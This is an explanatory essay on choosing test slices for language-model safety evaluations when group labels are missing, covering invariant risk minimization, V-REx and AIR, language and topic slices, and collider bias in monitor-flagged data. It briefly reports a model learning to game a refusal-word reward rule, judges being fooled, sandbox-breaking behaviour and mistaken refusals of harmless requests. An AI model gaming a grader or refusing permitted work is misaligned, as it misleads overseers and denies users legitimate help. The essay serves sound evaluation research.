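# Choosing test slices for safety evaluations of language models when groupings are unlabelled

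## What test slices are and why their labels are often missing

In a safety evaluation of a language model, evaluators send the model a set of prompts and have a person or a second model score each response as safe or unsafe. They then report the failure rate, which is the share of responses scored unsafe. On tests with right and wrong answers, it is the share of wrong answers. Developers include such figures in the reports they publish with new models. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on one of Anthropic's reports, gives a score of 99.78% on requests that break the rules and a refusal rate of 0.23% on requests that do not. Most of the mistaken refusals were on prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

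Each of those topics defines a slice, which is a subset of test examples that share a stated property, such as being about cybersecurity or being written in Thai. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* treats "subgroup", "subpopulation" and "stratum" as near-synonyms of "slice", and gives a medical example of why slices matter. Some classifiers that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays rely on seeing a chest drain, a tube that doctors typically insert as treatment. Such a classifier can have high overall accuracy and still miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, many of whom are still untreated.

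### What an average can hide

Suppose a model fails on 100 of 10,000 prompts, a failure rate of 1%. If 200 of the prompts are in Thai and 60 of the failures are among them, the model fails on 30% of that slice. The other 9,800 prompts contain the remaining 40 failures, a rate of about 0.4%. Someone who sees only the overall rate can't distinguish this model from one that fails on 1% of prompts in every language. A slice's lift is the failure rate inside it minus the rate outside it, which is 29.6 percentage points here.

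The average also depends on the mix of prompts in the test. If the developer launches the model in Thailand and Thai prompts grow from 2% of traffic to 20%, the model fails on about 6.3% of prompts, even though its behaviour in each language has not changed.

Those numbers are invented, but real failures do cluster. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) repeatedly sampled responses from a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on the same safety prompts. After five responses each, 4,923 prompts had shown no failure, but with up to 150 responses, 16.0% of them eventually did. Among the tenth of these prompts with the highest risk scores, which were computed from the prompts' text, 40.8% eventually failed, so the text helped predict failure. That tenth is not yet a useful slice, because nobody has said what its prompts have in common. *Safety and accuracy diverge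 across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on medical questions and found the highest-risk errors concentrated in a small set of questions. All 34 models got the worst one wrong, and 33 of them made an error with a high clinical risk. Randomly scattered errors would not produce that pattern, though a question that every model misses may deserve a check of its answer key.

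To compute a rate for each group, an evaluator needs group labels, which record the group each example belongs to. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) write a labelled example as a triple (x, y, g) of input, correct answer and group. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds, with most water birds over water and most land birds over land. Its four groups are the combinations of bird type and background. A classifier with ordinary training reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. When the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, the two figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

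The second figure in each pair is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. It is still a standard measure, and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses it as its main one, computed over subgroups fixed in advance. Fixing them in advance matters because merging two groups can raise worst-group accuracy but never lower it. An evaluator who never separates the birds by background will therefore report a higher figure for the same classifier.

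### Why the labels are missing

The cost of labelling depends on the property. Labelling 10,000 prompts for ten yes-or-no properties takes 100,000 judgments. At twenty seconds each and £11.20 an hour, the rate one study discussed below paid its participants, that costs about £6,200. This is affordable, and a language model can label a prompt's language or topic for less. Labels that require expertise are expensive. For example, a clinician has to judge whether a piece of advice would endanger a patient with a given illness, and several clinicians have to agree before the label is reliable.

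A second obstacle is that many properties belong to the user and do not appear in the prompt. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money. Another model then rated the safety of the answers on a seven-point scale, once with no information about the user and once with a profile written by professionals. Without a profile, the answers scored 5 ("safe"). With a profile, the same answers scored 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users, who had several compounding problems such as debt, isolation or chronic illness. Adding one, three or five personal facts to the prompts did not fully close the gap, whether the researchers chose facts that users said they would disclose or facts that professionals considered relevant. The scores are a model's judgments, not records of harm, and the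 researchers trust the direction of the effect more than its size. A test set of bare prompts cannot show a high failure rate among vulnerable users, because it does not record which users are vulnerable. To record this, a developer would have to collect information about people's debts and diagnoses.

Even with enough money and consent to label the data, nobody knows beforehand which properties will matter. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) considers labelling every relevant subclass before testing, and finds this limited by the understanding of whoever draws up the list. The plan does not protect any subclass missing from the list. For example, many X-ray collections do not record whether the patient had a chest drain. A drain is at least visible once someone thinks to look for it, but with a language model the property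 that matters could be a turn of phrase or the position of a request within a long document.

Sometimes the labels existed and someone discarded them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits. The original data came from different writers under different conditions, and the people who prepared the popular version shuffled it so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. The shuffling also erased the information about what stays the same from one writer to the next.

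Reconstructing missing labels is possible but unreliable. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) calls group annotations "rarely available in practice" and reports that the accuracy of labels from one automatic method was as low as 20% for minority groups.

### Two uses of a division

People divide data for two purposes, and a division that serves one may be useless for the other. In evaluation, the purpose is to find where the model fails, whatever the cause. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents a benchmark of ten datasets with a recorded source for every example. In one of them, a model that classifies land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

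Invariance-based learning aims to find features that have the same relation to the label in every subset of the data, so that a model can rely on those features and ignore the rest. These subsets are called environments. Each environment, such as the data from one hospital, country or year, is treated as coming from its own distribution.

Arjovsky and colleagues explain the idea with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels on sand, so a classifier can do well by using the background, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and 80% of the cows in one and 90% in the other stand on pasture. The background is a good clue in the pooled photographs, but separating them by country shows that the strength of this clue varies, while a cow's shape is an equally good guide in both. Shape is an invariant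 feature, while the background is a spurious one, which predicts the label in some environments and not in others.

### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) turns this observation into a training rule: find a representation of the input for which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. Solving that directly means solving a smaller optimization problem for each environment inside the main one, which is impractical. The version that people use, IRMv1, replaces the requirement with a penalty:

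minimise over Φ:  Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (the derivative of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

The symbols are easiest to follow in the coloured digits test problem from the same paper. Arjovsky and colleagues label the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, but flip the label at random in a quarter of the images, so a digit's shape matches its label 75% of the time. They then colour every image red or green. Colour matches the label in 80% of the images in the first training environment, 90% in the second, and only 10% in the test environment.

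Here e is a training environment, and Σₑ sums over the two environments. Φ is the whole model. It turns an image into a score that is positive for label 1, negative for label 0, and further from zero when the prediction is more confident. Rᵉ(Φ) is the risk, meaning the average loss on the images of environment e. Minimizing the sum of these risks alone would be ordinary training, with equal weight on each environment. The dummy classifier w is a single number that multiplies the score and stays fixed at 1 during training. It is included only to provide a derivative, which measures how much the loss in environment e would change if all the scores grew or shrank slightly. The derivative is zero when the model's confidence suits that environment. λ sets the weight on the squared derivative.

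The penalty applies to colour and not to shape because no single score for colour is best in both environments. With the usual logarithmic loss, a model that uses only colour does best with scores of plus or minus ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, in the first environment and ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.20, in the second. A model that uses only shape does best with ln(0.75/0.25), about 1.10, in either environment, so both of its derivatives can be zero. Trained on the pooled images, the colour model settles at about 1.73, which is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second, with derivatives of +0.087 and −0.087. These would cancel in a pooled average, but squaring them prevents that. The penalty is small, about 0.015 in total, while the colour model's summed risk is about 0.28 lower than the shape model's, so λ has to exceed roughly 19 before the shape model beats this particular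 colour model.

In the experiment, ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments but 17.1% in the test environment, where the link between colour and label was reversed. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. A model given greyscale digits, which could not use colour, scored 73.0% in the test. Researchers still use coloured digits. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) includes them among its four benchmarks and classifies the competing methods by whether they need group labels.

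The same digits show that a grouping can suit one use but not the other. A model that uses only colour fails on 20% of the images in one training environment and 10% in the other. Those two figures would give an evaluator little warning of the 90% failure rate at test time, but the small difference between them is what IRM needs. If the images are instead grouped by how legible the handwriting is, a model that uses shape may have very different failure rates across the groups, which is useful to an evaluator. But colour has the same relation to the label in each group, so the IRM penalty does not discourage the model from using it.

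The invariant risk minimization penalty can fail even when every example is labelled with the correct environment. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that, in a linear setting, the method needs more environments than there are features that vary between environments. They also proved that, in a non-linear setting, a model can have a penalty close to zero and still rely on those features for data far from the training set.

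Results outside the toy problem are mixed, and seem to depend heavily on how the data are divided into environments. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), a co-author of the IRM paper, grants that evidence of IRM's superiority over ordinary training "was limited". Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, got much better results on text. They planted shortcuts in book reviews, news articles and film plots, made each shortcut stronger in one training environment than in the other, and reversed it in the test. IRM beat ordinary training on this test in all nine set-ups, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ordinary training on data that resembled the training data. However, they had built the environments around a shortcut they already knew. In earlier work that they review, IRM brought little benefit when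 the environments were ordinary genres of text, and did better when researchers constructed them to differ in a known bias.

*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) applies a related idea to safety training. It analyses a penalty on the squared gap between a model's risks in two contexts, one with reliable supervision and one where the supervision may be noisy. With the plain penalty, training can narrow the gap by making the model worse in the reliable context. To avoid this, the paper treats the reliable context as a fixed reference, so that the penalty acts only on the other one.

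All of these methods require environments as input, and IRM includes no way to obtain them. Splitting a dataset at random doesn't help, because both halves follow the same distribution and no relation differs between them. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting on whatever variable is available can create new spurious correlations and destroy the invariant relation itself. Some researchers therefore infer environments from a first model's errors, while evaluators without labels search metadata or embeddings for places where errors concentrate. Lopez-Paz cites a remark from the philosophy of social science that there is no "golden recipe" for choosing environments, and calls this lack a central obstacle for machine learning too.

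## Slicing by natural groupings such as time, source, language and topic

Test data usually arrive in groups. A developer might gather some prompts from user traffic in March, buy others from a contractor, copy a few thousand from public benchmarks and pay translators for versions in Thai. Someone then shuffles everything into one file, as the people who prepared MNIST did with their handwriting samples. The easiest remedy for an evaluator without group labels is to keep the original divisions from data collection. *Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization* (Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel, 2020) argues for keeping such divisions in training. It notes that divisions by annotator, collection site and annotation interface are usually lost when people collate their data.

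Slicing prompts by natural groupings such as date, source or language requires no theory of why the model fails, only an extra column in the data file. These attributes are set before the model responds, so the response cannot affect which slice a prompt belongs to.

### Time and source

Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives two examples of environments: data from ten countries, and economic data divided into blocks of consecutive dates. When nobody has recorded the environments, Bühlmann suggests dividing sequential data into time blocks, cut where the data seem to change. In a safety evaluation, weekly or monthly blocks can reveal a new method of attack or a side effect of a safeguard update. If a model is tested on the same number of prompts each month and fails on 1% in each of the first five months and 4% in the sixth, the average failure rate of 1.5% doesn't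 show the increase in the sixth month.

Time blocks can mislead when the standard for a failure changes along with the prompts. A developer that tightens its policy in April will record more failures in May than in March for the same behaviour, unless it rescores the March responses under the new policy. Methods that search for invariant relations are conservative in this situation. Bühlmann explains that if the environments affect the outcome directly, the search typically rejects every set of variables when there is enough data, and so identifies no causes.

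Slicing by source can reveal the quirks of one dataset. A low failure rate on a public benchmark and a high one on a contractor's new prompts could mean that the developer trained the model on the benchmark, or that the contractor wrote harder prompts. The source label alone isn't enough to tell which. Sources can also differ in what they contain. Teney and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about pictures on the Visual Genome dataset and tested it on another, VQA v2. It got 47.11% of the open-ended questions right but only 0.11% of the yes-or-no questions, presumably because Visual Genome has hardly any of those.

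### Language

Language slices can show whether safety training done mostly in English carries over to other languages. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested three models on 60 harmful requests based on threats in West Africa, such as local fraud schemes and electoral interference. Native speakers wrote the Hausa versions so that they would not read like machine translations. Each request appeared in English and Hausa, and in four framings that placed it differently in time, giving 480 prompts and 1,440 responses across the three models. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the responses, and two experts annotated a random sample of 270 as a check.

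| Model | Safe responses in English | Safe responses in Hausa | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 30.8% | −14.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.4% | 27.9% | +2.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 37.1% | 44.6% | +7.5 |

The expected gap appears only in GPT-5.1. Averaged over the three models, the rates are 36.0% in English and 34.4% in Hausa, so pooling the models would hide it. Each rate in the table is based on 240 responses. If these were independent, the standard error of each difference would be about four points, so chance would be unlikely to explain the difference for GPT-5.1 but could explain the one for Claude. This is only a rough guide, because all the responses come from the same 60 requests.

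Said and Sani attribute Claude's better result in Hausa to its tendency to refuse when uncertain. If that is right, Claude may also refuse harmless questions in Hausa more often, but the test contained only harmful ones. The scoring model may also be less accurate in Hausa, which could create or hide a gap between languages.

There are two ways to build language slices. Translating the same requests keeps the topic constant, so a gap between slices can be attributed to language. Collecting prompts from speakers of each language shows what they ask for, but topic then varies with language. Said and Sani compromised by choosing locally realistic threats and writing all of them in both languages.

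Language may also alter the effect of a safety measure. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, simulated groups of ten agents and increased the proportion instructed to behave safely. An index of harmful group behaviour fell by 1.844 standard deviations in English but rose by 0.771 in Japanese. Of the 16 languages tested, eight showed the intended reduction and the other eight showed no effect or an increase. The index is a composite score from simulations rather than a failure rate, and the increase in Japanese depended on the model. Still, an evaluator who had tested those instructions only in English would have recommended them for Japanese users.

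Many evaluators test only in English. Fukui cites a review of nearly 300 publications which found that English-only work still dominates safety research. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* reports that, in English-only tests, Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that break the rules.

### Topic, conversation length and users in published reports

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, more often divide results by topic or hazard category. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has separate evaluations for child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, political bias and election integrity. It also separates coding, computer use and web browsing in its evaluations of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

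Splitting results by hazard category can show that an overall figure mostly reflects one kind of user. Anthropic's safety classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity but only about 40% in biology, so the overall figure overstates the change for biologists. If those two areas account for all the blocks, about three-quarters of the earlier ones were in cybersecurity. A block can be correct, so these figures don't measure how often the classifiers fail. To judge the classifiers in each area, an evaluator would need the share of harmless requests they block and the share of harmful ones they let through.

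The categories change from one card to the next. *Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to the card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists three changes. Anthropic added a category for illegal and controlled substances, split suicide and self-harm from disordered eating, and merged child grooming with the sexualisation of children. Someone following one hazard over several models can therefore compare only at the coarser level, and needs the number of prompts in each category to do so. Mythos Preview's overall harmless response rate was 97.84%, 1.4 percentage points below that of Claude Opus 4.6, but readers can't tell from an overall rate which hazard accounts for the drop.

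Model cards also divide results by how the model runs. Claude Opus 4.1 failed on 1.55% of the harmful requests in its standard mode and 0.94% with extended thinking, where it reasons at length before answering. Anthropic gives margins of 0.46 and 0.36 points, so the difference is at the edge of what chance could produce. However, *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports that extended thinking raised that model's rate of mistaken refusals.

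Grouping tests by conversation length can reveal failures that build up over several messages. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. Testing only single requests or only longer conversations would have given a misleading picture of the change. The evaluator should fix the number of turns in advance. In live conversations, a user may continue because the model has started to comply, so length can depend on the behaviour being tested.

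User populations are the hardest of these groupings to obtain, but they are useful partly because some users are vulnerable, like those Kempermann and colleagues studied. Country, age band and account type are often recorded even when debts and diagnoses are not. Evaluators can also group users by access level. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, one for the public and one for vetted organisations. A failure rate measured on one does not apply to the other, so each section of the card states which configuration Anthropic tested.

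### What a grouping adds in training

An evaluator can use any of these groupings to compare failure rates. Teney and colleagues tested whether a grouping also helps a model ignore spurious features, using questions about pictures. In the usual training data, the most common answer to questions that begin "What sport" is tennis, so a model can do well without using the picture. The VQA-CP benchmark rearranges the data so that the most common answer changes from tennis in training to skiing in the test.

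Each training question came with one of 65 type labels, based on its form. Teney and colleagues dealt the types at random into equally large environments, splitting a type where necessary. One shared network then turned each picture and question into features, and each environment had its own classifier on top. The training objective was

minimise over θ and all Wₑ:  Σₑ Lₑ(Wₑ, θ) + λ · Varₑ(Wₑ)

where θ stands for the weights of the shared network, Wₑ for the weights of the classifier in environment e, and Lₑ for the loss on that environment's questions. A feature whose link to the answer differs between environments calls for different classifier weights, and the variance term makes such differences costly. The network does better with features that one set of weights can use everywhere. At test time, the model uses the average of the classifiers. The aim is the same as in invariant risk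 minimization, but this penalty compares the classifiers directly, whereas IRMv1 uses a derivative of the loss.

On questions other than yes-or-no and number questions, ordinary training reached 43.33% test accuracy. Training with environments made by a random split reached 43.51%, which is no real improvement. Training with environments based on the question types reached 47.60%, but lowered accuracy by about 0.9 points on data that resembled the training set. Teney and colleagues also made environments without the type labels, by clustering the questions according to the words they contained. This reached 46.35%, about 70% of the gain from using the labelled types, and accuracy was higher when the clusters agreed more closely with those types.

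The gain of 4.3 points is probably close to a best case, because the environments were grouped by question type and VQA-CP had been built by changing the link between question type and answer. Even the clustering relied on prior knowledge, since Teney and colleagues chose to cluster the questions and not the pictures. They accept that input–label pairs alone cannot separate reliable relations from spurious ones, and attribute the improvement to the knowledge used in the grouping.

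Grouping by source produced a much smaller gain. Treating VQA v2 and Visual Genome as two environments, rather than merging them, raised accuracy on VQA v2 from 63.32% to 63.80%. The two gains were measured on different tests, so they are not strictly comparable, but it would be unwise to expect a four-point gain from whatever source labels are available.

### How finely to divide

In the VQA-CP experiment, accuracy peaked at 15 environments and then declined. Teney and colleagues think that with more environments, each one had too little data and variety. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, describe a more general trade-off. Their method looks for the direct causes of an outcome by testing whether each possible set of candidate variables has the same relation to the outcome in all environments. It reports only the variables that appear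 in every set that passes.

With a single environment there is nothing to compare, so even the empty set passes and the method reports no causes. Environments that closely resemble each other rule out few sets. Adding environments can only rule out more sets, so, sampling error aside, the list of identified causes can grow but not shrink. Merging two environments has the opposite effect, because a difference that would have ruled out a set may disappear when the two distributions are mixed. However, merging also gives each test more data, and so a better chance of detecting any difference that remains.

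Peters and colleagues offer two ways to choose the groups. A researcher with enough observations in every known group can decide beforehand not to merge any. Otherwise, the researcher can try several mergers and combine the results, using a stricter significance level to allow for the extra tests. In their framework, the main risk of a poor choice is missing true causes. The chance of naming any false cause stays below the chosen level however one merges the groups, as long as the outcome does not influence the grouping.

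A study of yeast genes that Bühlmann reviews shows that merging environments can leave a method with very few findings. The researchers had 160 measurements of ordinary yeast and 1,479 of strains with one gene deleted. They had no repeat measurements of any deletion, so they merged all 1,479 into one environment. Among 6,170 genes, the method found only eight cause-and-effect pairs, six of which proved to be strong effects of a deletion.

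The same choice would arise in an ordinary safety evaluation with 1,000 prompts, 50 in each of 20 languages. Two failures in one language give a failure rate of 4%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 0.5% to 14%, which is too wide to be much use. If the evaluator merges the languages into groups of five, ten failures among a group's 250 prompts also give 4%, with an interval of about 2% to 7%. But all ten could be in one language, where the model would then be failing on 20% of prompts. The evaluator can avoid this choice by collecting more prompts in the languages that matter most.

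### Writing one intent in several contexts

When the collected data contain no suitable grouping, an evaluator can create one by writing requests with the same intent in several contexts, as in the paired English and Hausa requests. Because the intent stays the same, any difference in the model's behaviour must come from the context or from randomness in its responses.

This also works in training. About 17% of the training questions in another picture dataset, GQA, come with rephrasings, and Teney and colleagues built four environments that each contained one version of every question. Accuracy clearly improved when training data were scarce, but the improvement disappeared on the full dataset. Simply adding the rephrasings to the training set did not help.

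One way to score constructed groups is to count a group as correct only if the model handles every version correctly. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* calls this group accuracy and finds it far lower than accuracy on individual prompts. On safety prompts built by a different procedure from the paper's training prompts, GPT-5.2 was right on 85.05% of individual prompts but on only 26.47% of groups. Group accuracy depends on group size, so results from benchmarks with different numbers of versions per group are not comparable. For example, a model that failed independently on 15% of prompts would pass about 27% of groups of eight.

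The same paper tries to train models to behave consistently across contexts, and tests V-REx, an earlier method that adds the variance of the risks to their average:

minimise over θ:  (1/|C|) Σ_c R_c(θ) + λ · Var_c[R_c(θ)]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, C is the set of contexts, |C| is the number of contexts, and R_c is the risk in context c. In this paper, the risk is the negative of the average reward. One context might be a multiple-choice question that a program can grade, and another might be an open-ended request whose answer a second model has to judge.

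The penalty can reward making a model worse. Suppose the risk is the failure rate, and the model fails on 5% of the multiple-choice items and 35% of the open-ended ones. The average is 0.20 and the variance is 0.0225, so with λ = 10 the objective equals 0.425. Training can reduce it by improving the open-ended answers, but also by making the multiple-choice answers worse. If the multiple-choice failure rate rises to 25% and nothing else changes, the objective falls to 0.325, even though the average failure rate rises from 20% to 30%. With two contexts, making the better one slightly worse reduces the objective whenever λ times the gap between their failure rates is greater than 1.

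Improving open-ended answers is difficult when the judge is unreliable, so making the multiple-choice answers worse may be the easier route.

Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), the fixed-reference method mentioned earlier, blocks that route. With the reliably graded context as the anchor, it replaces the variance with

Σ_{c ≠ anchor} (R_c(θ) − τ)²

where τ is the model's current risk on the anchor. The training procedure keeps this reference fixed by treating τ as a constant when it computes derivatives. AIR also pushes an open-ended context down if it earns more reward than the anchor, on the assumption that the model has found a way to fool the judge. This could penalise real improvements, and the method depends heavily on a good anchor.

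The experiments used Qwen 2.5, a model with 14 billion parameters, and a standard reinforcement learning method called GRPO. For the final evaluation, GPT-4.1 scored the open-ended answers again. The results on safety prompts were:

| Training | Group accuracy, prompts like those in training | Group accuracy, prompts built differently | Accuracy per prompt, prompts built differently |
|---|---|---|---|
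| GRPO | 71.15% | 13.73% | 73.04% |
| GRPO with V-REx | 35.40% | 8.82% | 62.25% |
| GRPO with AIR | 84.62% | 60.78% | 88.24% |

V-REx halved group accuracy on familiar prompts. That result combines anchors and open-ended prompts, so it doesn't prove that the anchors became worse. The mathematics results support that explanation, though, because a program can check most of those answers and V-REx lowered group accuracy there only from 64.60% to 60.71%. A smaller λ might also have done less damage. AIR scored 63.72% on familiar mathematics problems, slightly below plain GRPO, but it raised group accuracy from 40.71% to 61.06% on problems built differently.

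In a further test, the researchers replaced the judge with a rule that rewarded any open-ended answer containing refusal words. The model trained with plain GRPO learned to earn nearly the full reward, but its answers were poor by the standards of a proper judge. The model trained with AIR also earned the reward, and its answers remained good by those standards.

Evaluators can make the same mistake as V-REx if they look only at the gaps between slices. In one of Said and Sani's framings, GPT-5.1 gave safe responses to 16.7% of the English requests and 15.0% of the Hausa requests. The model failed on more than four requests in five in each language, but an evaluator checking for fairness between languages might call this a success because the lift of the Hausa slice is only 1.7 percentage points. Users of both languages were better protected in the plain present-tense framing, where 61.7%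 of the English responses and 30.0% of the Hausa responses were safe, even though the gap was 31.7 points. Evaluators should therefore publish the failure rate of each slice and treat the differences between slices as secondary.

### When the metadata do not vary with the cause

Keeping the natural groupings does not help if the convenient ones are unrelated to the failures. In Said and Sani's data, averaged over the three models, the share of safe responses differs by only 1.5 points between the two languages but ranges from 15.6% to 57.2% across the four framings. Each framing makes up a quarter of the prompts in each language, so comparing the languages can't reveal this variation. An evaluator with the same 1,440 responses and only a language label would see two similar slices and might conclude that the failures were spread evenly.

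If every slice contains the same mix of framings, the grouping is no better for invariance-based training than the random split that gained Teney and colleagues nothing. Dividing the data into twenty such languages instead of two would only produce twenty similar failure rates, each less certain than the original two.

It is better to start from a suspected cause and ask which available columns might vary with it. Someone who suspects a certain framing could compare a source where that framing is common, such as questions from history students, with one where it is rare. This only works for causes someone has already thought of. Said and Sani could measure the effect of framing because they wrote the framings themselves. A log of ordinary user traffic has a column for the date and probably one for the language, but none for framing.

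## Slices defined by the model's own behaviour

A traffic log with no column for framing still records how long each response was, whether the model refused, whether the user complained, and sometimes the reasoning the model wrote first. Evaluation logs usually also record whether the answer was correct. Grouping by these columns requires no extra labelling and often reveals slices with very different failure rates. Those differences are harder to interpret than differences between dates or languages, because the model's behaviour affects which slice each example falls into.

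Slices defined by the model's own behaviour are endogenous, meaning that membership depends on the outcome under study or on something the tested model produced. Slices based on date, source or language are exogenous, because membership is fixed before the model responds.

If a model fails on 8% of prompts longer than 500 words and 2% of shorter ones, a user who sends similar long prompts can expect more failures, whatever the reason. But if 8% of its responses longer than 500 words are failures, compared with 2% of shorter ones, the explanation may simply be that instructions for making a weapon take more words than a refusal. Capping responses at 500 words might then produce the same failures in fewer words. A developer also couldn't use response length to send risky prompts to a stricter safeguard, because the length isn't known until the model has written the response.

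### Splitting on effects of the outcome

Peters and colleagues give a rule for which variables a researcher may split on. Since their method finds no causes in data from a single environment, they ask whether a researcher can create environments by cutting such data into blocks. The answer is yes, if the cut uses a variable U that is neither the outcome Y nor an effect of Y, direct or indirect. A variable that precedes Y in time meets this condition. The reason is that

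Y given X_S*  has the same distribution as  Y given X_S* and h(U) = z

where X_S* stands for the direct causes of Y, h(U) is whatever function of U defines the blocks, and z is one particular block. Once the direct causes are known, the block adds no information about the outcome.

An effect of the outcome adds information about the outcome, even when its causes are held fixed. Suppose Y is whether a response is unsafe, and 100 of 1,000 responses are unsafe, all to requests that are alike in every relevant cause. If half the requests arrived in March and half in April, about 10% of the responses in each month will be unsafe. Now split the responses into two blocks by whether the user reported them. If users report 50 of the 100 unsafe responses and 45 of the 900 safe ones, 53% of the reported responses are unsafe, compared with 5.5% of the unreported ones. A method that searches for stable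 relations would reject the true causes, because the same causes go with different rates of unsafe responses in the two blocks.

The rule limits false findings but does not guarantee any true ones. Peters and colleagues do not establish how many causes a researcher can identify from blocks made this way.

Bühlmann extends the guarantee against false causes to environments that an algorithm estimates from the data, as long as the partition does not involve effects of the outcome. The guarantee therefore holds for clusters of prompts but not for clusters of responses. It also doesn't cover partitions based on the errors of a model in training, because computing an error requires the outcome.

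Slices based on the model's own text count as endogenous, even when the text, such as written reasoning, comes before the final action. Something inside the model that the evaluator cannot measure, such as whether it has recognised a request as a trick, could shape both the reasoning and the action. The rule does not justify splitting on the text just because it came first, since Peters and colleagues mainly consider settings in which no hidden variable influences the outcome.

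### Collider bias

A collider is a variable that two others influence. Looking only at examples with one value of the collider can create an association between the two influences that does not exist in the full data. *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2018) gives the example of a party where some guests develop a fever, either from eating tainted sandwiches or from flu they already had. Having flu and eating the sandwiches are unrelated among all the guests but negatively associated among those with a fever, since a feverish guest who skipped the sandwiches must have had flu.

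A safety evaluation can have the same structure:

cybersecurity topic → flagged for review ← unsafe response

Suppose an automatic monitor reacts to both cybersecurity vocabulary and unsafe content. The data contain 1,000 transcripts about cybersecurity and 1,000 about medicine, with 100 unsafe transcripts in each group. In cybersecurity, the monitor flags 90 of the unsafe transcripts and 450 of the safe ones. In medicine, it flags 80 of the unsafe transcripts and 45 of the safe ones. As a result, 17% of the flagged cybersecurity transcripts are unsafe, compared with 64% of the flagged medical ones. A reviewer who sees only flagged transcripts would conclude that the model is much less safe on medicine, although 10% of its responses are unsafe on both topics.

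Selection can also create a positive association. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, when the two properties are independent in the full data, the direction of the association depends on four probabilities of selection. It is given by the sign of a difference: the probability for examples with both properties times the probability for examples with neither, minus the product of the two probabilities for examples with exactly one. Here the difference is 0.90 × 0.05 − 0.50 × 0.80 = −0.355, so the association is negative. For a monitor that flagged 90% of transcripts with both properties, 10% of those with one and 5% of those with neither, the difference would be +0.035, so the association would be positive. Of the transcripts it flagged, 50% of those about cybersecurity and 18% of those about medicine would be unsafe.

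If each property multiplied the chance of a flag by four, from 5% with neither property to 20% with one and 80% with both, the two products would be equal and the flagged transcripts would show no bias. But evaluators rarely know these probabilities, so they usually can't tell in which direction a comparison among flagged transcripts is biased.

### How far a filter can move a rate

A filter can also distort a single rate. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derive the size of the distortion. Let A be 1 if a transcript shows the behaviour of interest and 0 otherwise, and let C be 1 if the evaluator keeps the transcript and 0 otherwise. With E standing for the average over all transcripts, E[A] is the overall rate and E[AC] is the share of transcripts that show the behaviour and survive the filter. Then

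rate among kept − overall rate  =  E[AC]/E[C] − E[A]  =  (E[AC] − E[A]·E[C]) / E[C]  =  Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The last step uses the definition of covariance and the fact that E[C] is the probability of keeping a transcript. The formula holds for any filter and any behaviour, and requires no assumptions about causes.

An evaluator has 1,000 transcripts, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter that keeps 600. If 90 of the kept transcripts are harmful, the covariance between being harmful and being kept is 0.09 − 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.03. Dividing by 0.60 gives a gap of 5 percentage points, so the evaluator reports a harm rate of 15% instead of 10%. If 30 of the kept transcripts are harmful, the covariance is −0.03 and the evaluator reports 5%. The filter leaves the rate unchanged only if 60 of the kept transcripts are harmful.

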